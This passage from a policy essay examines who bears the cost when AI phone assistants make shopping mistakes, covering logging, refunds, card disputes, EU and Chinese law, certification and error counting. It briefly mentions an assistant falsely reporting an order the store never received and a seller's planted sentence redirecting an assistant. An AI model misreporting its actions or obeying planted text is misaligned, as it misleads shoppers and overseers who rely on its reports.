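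The user's Gemini history fills part of the gap. It stores prompts and responses, and even if the user turns it off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours, as 9to5Google explains. Users who kept their history used to have to let Google use it to improve its products. In November, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* that they no longer have to, so more shoppers may keep a copy of what they asked for. The stored responses are weaker evidence than the prompts, because an assistant can report an order that the store never received.

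To settle a dispute over a purchase, a record would need to include:

- the request in the shopper's own words, with the answers to any questions
- the versions of the model, the assistant and the store's app
- each tap or function call, with the screenshot or values behind it
- the exact prompt the shopper approved, and when
- the store's order number, so that somebody can compare the two sets of records.

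The record also has to resist tampering, because the company that keeps it may be at fault. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry invalidates every later code. The company could still rewrite the whole record unless the phone sent the latest code to someone else, such as the store, when the order went through.

Keeping all this puts the shopper's privacy at risk. A folder of screenshots shows where they live, what they eat and perhaps what a friend just wrote. The phone could encrypt the folder and release only the screenshots from the disputed errand. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026) describes a similar compromise in Android's beta for a different kind of data. Owners can log what leaves the part of the phone that processes sensitive data, either in limited form for three days or in full for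 12 hours, and can download or delete the logs.

### Stopping and undoing

Stopping an assistant prevents further actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken. In the code that utzcoz examined, one warning screen offers "Wait" or "Stop", and "Stop" closes the virtual device. If the assistant was shopping, the store's servers still keep whatever it had already sent, including a half-filled cart.

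How long an action stays reversible depends mostly on the app and the people at the other end:

| Action | Who can reverse it | For how long | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add milk to the cart | The shopper | Until payment | Nothing |
| Delete photos on an iPhone | The owner | About 30 days | Nothing |
| Send an iMessage | The sender | Two minutes | The recipient may have read it |
| Place a grocery order | The shopper at first, then the store | Often until packing starts | A temporary hold on the card |
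| Start a free trial | The shopper | Until the first charge | Contact details held by the seller |
| Capture a private message | Nobody | Never | The screenshot, and any copies |

An assistant can make its work easier to undo by saving each old value before changing it. If it notes that the address was "Home" and that the cart already held one carton of milk, someone can restore both. It should ask before repairing its own mistakes, though, just as it asks before paying. An assistant that confused Tuesday's order with Friday's might cancel the wrong one.

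After a serious mistake, the owner may want to revoke the assistant's access to the store's app. Google's *AppInteractionManager* describes settings screens for this, which list either the apps that an assistant can use or the assistants that can use an app. Revoking access prevents the assistant from placing more orders through the app, but does not stop a delivery already on its way.

### From a wrong order to a refund

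Suppose Tuesday's groceries are sitting outside the mother's empty house. The assistant chose that address from the saved list, and when it handed over to the shopper for payment, the shopper paid without noticing the wrong address.

The shopper would ask the store first. Its records show a normal login, a saved address, a valid payment and a photo of the bags on the doorstep, so as far as it can tell, it delivered exactly what was ordered from the shopper's account. It may refund a good customer anyway, but it has no obvious reason to accept blame.

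The shopper could then dispute the charge with the card issuer. Under US credit card rules, the issuer must receive written notice of a billing error within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the error. The shopper might argue that the goods weren't delivered as agreed, and the store would reply with the photo and the address. It would be even harder to claim that the charge was unauthorised, because the shopper asked for the errand and pressed the button. The rules define unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The shopper would have a better case if the assistant had paid by itself after a stray tap, but the issuer could still argue that anyone who lets an assistant into a store's app has given it apparent authority to buy.

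That leaves the companies behind the phone and the assistant, which may be different. Google's help page makes the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes. To challenge this, the shopper would have to show that the assistant picked the address, and that the approval prompt left it out or hid it. Each party lacks something that another one has:

| Party | What it must decide | What it already has | What it needs from others |
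|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Whom to ask for a refund | The request and the groceries | The assistant's actions and the prompt as it appeared |
| Store | Whether it filled the order correctly | The items, address, login and delivery photo | Proof that an assistant placed the order, and what the shopper had asked for |
| Card issuer | Whether the shopper authorised the charge | The amount, the store and the date | The cart and address that the shopper approved |
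| Phone maker | Whether the phone or the assistant failed | Software versions and session records | The assistant's screenshots and the store's order |

A signed approval like the ones AP2 uses would give the card issuer much of what it lacks, if the checkout record included the address. The record would also have to be kept for much longer than a seven-day log. An order placed just after one statement closes may not appear on a statement for a month, so the shopper could have about 90 days to complain.

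For small losses, an automatic refund may be cheaper than an investigation. At the limit of 1 wrong order in 1,000, refunding the full $62 for each wrong order would cost $620,000 a week on ten million weekly orders, or about six cents an order. Some people would make false claims, but the assistant's maker could limit these by checking each claim against its own log. Refunds would also give the maker much more reason to reduce the error rate than it has if shoppers bear the cost.

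### What the law reaches

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if nobody was negligent, and treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, whether the software runs on the phone or in the cloud, according to heise online's *EU directive*. If an assistant accepted the nut cereal and someone with an allergy became ill, that person could have a claim. So could an owner whose family photos the assistant had permanently deleted. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss doesn't trigger this liability by itself, so it wouldn't help a shopper who had only paid for the wrong groceries.

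The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from December 9, which older accounts give. Courts may have to decide whether an assistant released earlier becomes a new product when its maker replaces the model. Injured people have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and their rights normally expire after ten years, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

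Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after a week could therefore hurt its own defense. Manufacturers also cannot remove this liability through a contract or a help page statement about users' responsibility.

Claims based on contracts and warranties, which the European Union left to national law, suit an ordinary mistake better than claims under the product liability directive. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, a company's public statements help determine what customers can reasonably expect. Google's promise that Gemini won't spend money before the user has reviewed the details could therefore help an overcharged shopper more than the product liability directive.

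The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting security problems. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The dishonest sauce seller's planted sentence might count as exploiting a flaw, though makers could dispute that, while ordering a second lot of milk plainly doesn't.

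The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and on AI in certain regulated products. Neither category includes grocery shopping. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents, but the Act limits that term to harms such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.

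In China, the E-Commerce Law says that a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. This seems to cover an assistant's ordinary mistakes, so the shopper would be bound by the order unless they could show why it shouldn't stand. Chinese consumers can return most online purchases, but not fresh food, within seven days without giving a reason. Before going on sale, the Doubao phone needed its AI model registered and a licence to connect to the phone network, which it received on September 1, as 宁 reports. Neither is evidence of how well it shops. Speakers at the Fudan seminar also warned that assistants complicate the chain of authorisation and make it harder to establish the facts in criminal cases.

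| Rules | In force | Do they compensate for a wrong order? | What they mainly reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Products released after December 8, 2026 | No, if only money is lost | Injury, property damage, lost data |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | September 11, 2026 | No | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| AI Act high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | No | Listed uses and regulated products |
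| China's E-Commerce Law | 2019 | No, the order normally binds the shopper | Contracts made by automated systems |

### Who checks from outside

Google says that key parts of its AI security architecture are open source, "binary transparent" and audited by outside experts. Open source lets anyone read the code. Binary transparency means publishing a fingerprint of each official release in a public log, so that an examiner can check whether a phone runs the same software as everyone else's. Together, these can reveal a secret change that sends screenshots to a new destination. But the phrase "key parts" doesn't specify which parts, and Google offers the audits as proof of how it handles data, not of how well Gemini carries out tasks such as shopping.

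Counterpoint Research's scorecard compares phones on data security, transparency and control. Google's Pixel 11 did well, while Apple was strong on security but made the AI's activity harder to see. Counterpoint also surveyed 12,225 smartphone users in six countries, and many were willing to let agents use personal data with strong safeguards. Buyers can use a scorecard like this to check whether a phone has a pause button, but it doesn't measure how often users will need to press it.

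Existing and planned certificates give limited evidence that an assistant will carry out a user's request correctly. The certificate the EU plans for assistants whose developers want access to Android covers privacy, security and integrity. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI work, but a well-managed company can still release an assistant that orders twice as much milk as the user asked for. AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 for agents that businesses buy, is more relevant because it requires outside tests of an agent's behaviour, but a certificate based on tests of customer service chats would be weak evidence that an agent can order groceries correctly.

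### Counting incidents

Nobody can calculate an error rate from news stories or complaints alone. Makers would have to publish the number of errands and failures, and separate the failures by claim. They should also count near misses, such as a wrong address that the shopper corrected at the checkout. In the US, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. App developers and phone makers might be franker with a similar body than with a regulator or a business partner.

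Comparing two sources can reveal how many failures both have missed. Suppose that in ten million orders, the store's records reveal 60 deliveries to the wrong address and reports to the assistant's maker reveal 40, with 12 cases on both lists. If the sources are independent, the total is roughly

N ≈ (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The maker's reports include 12 of the store's 60 cases, or a fifth, so the maker's 40 reports are probably about a fifth of all cases, which puts the total at about 200. That is twice the limit of 1 in 100,000, which allows 100, although the 88 different deliveries on the two lists would be within it. The true number could be higher still, because a customer who complains to the store is probably more likely to complain to the maker too, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

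Reports of errors also have to arrive quickly. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after two months. In that time, an assistant that places ten million orders a week would have placed more than 80 million orders.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Google has little reason to be the first to publish a failure rate, because a company that reported one wrong order in 500 would look worse than a rival that published nothing. Compulsory testing would remove that disadvantage. It would also protect people such as the shopper's mother, who never chose the assistant. Lawsuits are a poor substitute when most losses are around $60, because hardly anyone will sue over that amount, however many losses there are.

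Tests go out of date quickly, which is an argument against setting standards now. The best agents went from failing most AndroidWorld tasks to completing all of them in about two and a half years. If a law passed in 2024 had required a score of 90%, it might have kept every assistant off the market at first, and today it would hardly distinguish between the best ones. The test wouldn't have checked whether an assistant signed users up for memberships they didn't want. Companies also train for any test they know in advance. Supporting the strictest claims takes millions of trials, which would be a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a small rival, so a demanding test could prevent the competition that the EU wants to create by opening Android.

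At the Fudan seminar, Zhai Wei suggested industry agreements as a supplement to competition law, which applies only after harm has occurred. Companies could revise an agreement faster than a parliament could amend a law, but they would also be setting the standards by which they are judged.

It would be better to make the slow-changing parts compulsory now. Rules could require makers to publish specific claims with the tests behind them, keep records for as long as a customer can dispute a charge, and report failures along with the number of errands. An outside laboratory could choose the test errands, keep some of them secret and replace them every few months. It also seems safe to require today that an assistant be unable to charge a card before the user has approved the order. Other pass marks could wait for a year or two of comparable figures, since nobody outside the companies knows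 what error rate a good assistant can achieve.
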